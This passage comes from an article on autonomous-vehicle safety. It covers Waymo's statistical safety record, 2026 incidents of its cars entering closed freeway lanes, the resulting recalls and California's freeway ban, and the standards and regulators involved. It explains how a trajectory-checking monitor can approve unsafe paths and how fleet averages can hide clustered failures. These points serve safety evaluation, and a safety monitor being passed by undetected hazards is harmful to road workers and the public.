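None of these limits is below the human rate of 1.09, so this record cannot yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The comparison is rough, because RAND's rate counts deaths on all American roads, while Waymo's figures count cars in crashes on city streets. Measuring the fatality rate would take much longer than putting a limit on it, because an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 fatal crashes, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

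The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries and deaths combined, because the difference from the human benchmark is very large and therefore easier to establish. Three crashes give an upper limit of about 0.029 per million miles, so the true rate is probably at least 86% below the benchmark.

The calculation treats 271.3 million miles as the record of a single driver, although Waymo has changed the software many times. Suppose a new version drives 20 million miles without a serious injury. Those miles alone would show only that its serious-injury rate is below 0.15 per million miles, which is about 30% below the human rate. Combining versions gives a tighter limit but assumes that no update made the car much less safe. Waymo relies on testing before release to justify that assumption.

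### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the following spring its cars began driving into roadworks. The table draws on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and on press accounts of later filings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
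| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles, updates their software and begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
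| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

For the June recall, Waymo sent new software to the cars, which it owns, and replaced no parts. The software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in them. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing on the three entries that followed the second update. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo had not found a final remedy by the end of November and was keeping its robotaxis off freeways until it did.

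California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November and a car that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) quotes the department's complaint that the incursions recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

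In the June recall report, Waymo gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not identify which part of the software was responsible. None of these sources attributes the failure to reinforcement learning, and a system with hand-written priorities could fail in the same way.

If Waymo's checking layer monitors every trajectory, as the company says, it presumably approved the ones that led cars into closed lanes. A failure to detect the closure would explain this, because a path along an apparently open lane breaks no physical limit or traffic law. As with the shields described earlier, a rule against entering closed lanes helps only when the car has detected that a lane is closed.

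Other recalls also concern particular situations. The second recall in November followed a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, where a car travelling at higher speeds might detect water it could not cross and slow down without stopping. Better perception alone would not have been enough in that case, because the car had already detected the hazard.

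NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. KataGo also kept failing after its developers' repairs, though its failures, unlike those of Waymo's cars, came from deliberate attacks.

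### How a good average can hide a bad failure

A fleet with a low overall crash rate can still fail badly in one situation, just as a car that crashes on every foggy trip can meet a limit on its average cost. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, including 1,000 in closed lanes, where it has one injury crash. Its rate in those lanes is 1,000 injury crashes per million miles, about 265 times the human average. But that crash raises the fleet's overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.68, which is still 82% below the human average.

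Waymo's actual record was even less useful for detecting the problem. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and it would not have counted the closed-lane incidents anyway because they caused no crashes. An average also combines the risks to everyone on the road, even though safer junctions across town do little to protect a construction worker behind a row of cones.

These failures also tend to cluster, because cars running the same software share its weaknesses. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. The 3/n rule assumes independent events, so it can make a fleet's record look more informative than it is. A million miles on ordinary streets provide almost no evidence of how the cars will handle a layout of cones that none of them has encountered.

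Safety around a specific hazard is better measured per encounter than per mile. If a car passes 3,000 varied lane closures without entering one, its failure rate per closure is probably below one in 1,000. Developers can stage many of these encounters on a test track or in a simulator if they have anticipated the hazard and can reproduce it accurately. Potter reports that California wants this kind of evidence from Waymo, which must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before freeways reopen to its cars.

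### What standards and regulators require

None of the main standards requires a mathematical proof that a self-driving car will not crash. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera cannot see through fog. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A formal proof can be part of a safety case, alongside test results, crash data and engineering judgement.

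Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the company's own safety case. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Waymo assesses against twelve criteria before each major change. The company argues that no single measure can establish safety, and it acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a car is ready. The word "unreasonable" leaves more room for judgement than a hard guarantee would. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a somewhat more concrete standard, that of careful and competent human drivers.

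In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it doesn't approve driving software before a company releases it. California requires permits, and companies there must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service, with light vehicles covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury shows only that the injury rate is below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human benchmark, so the requirement cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though it can expose an obviously bad one.

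Besides the mileage condition, the 2026 rules include stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and wider data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), reviews plans for protecting passengers and approved Waymo's latest plan in August.

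Stricter demands before deployment would delay the safety benefits of robotaxis. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo estimates that its fleet has been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. A regulator that insisted on proof of safety would probably have kept those cars off the road. The argument for early deployment is convincing for city streets, where the record is good, but it does not justify driving through roadworks. Regulators can treat the two separately, as California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the streets open.

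One of California's new rules comes close to a formal safety specification. During an emergency, local officials can send companies the boundaries of an area that driverless cars must not enter, and any car already inside must leave. A program can enforce this by comparing a planned path with a map, without recognising a cone or a police officer's signal. The same check would work equally well for planned roadworks, as long as somebody reports the closure before the first car arrives.
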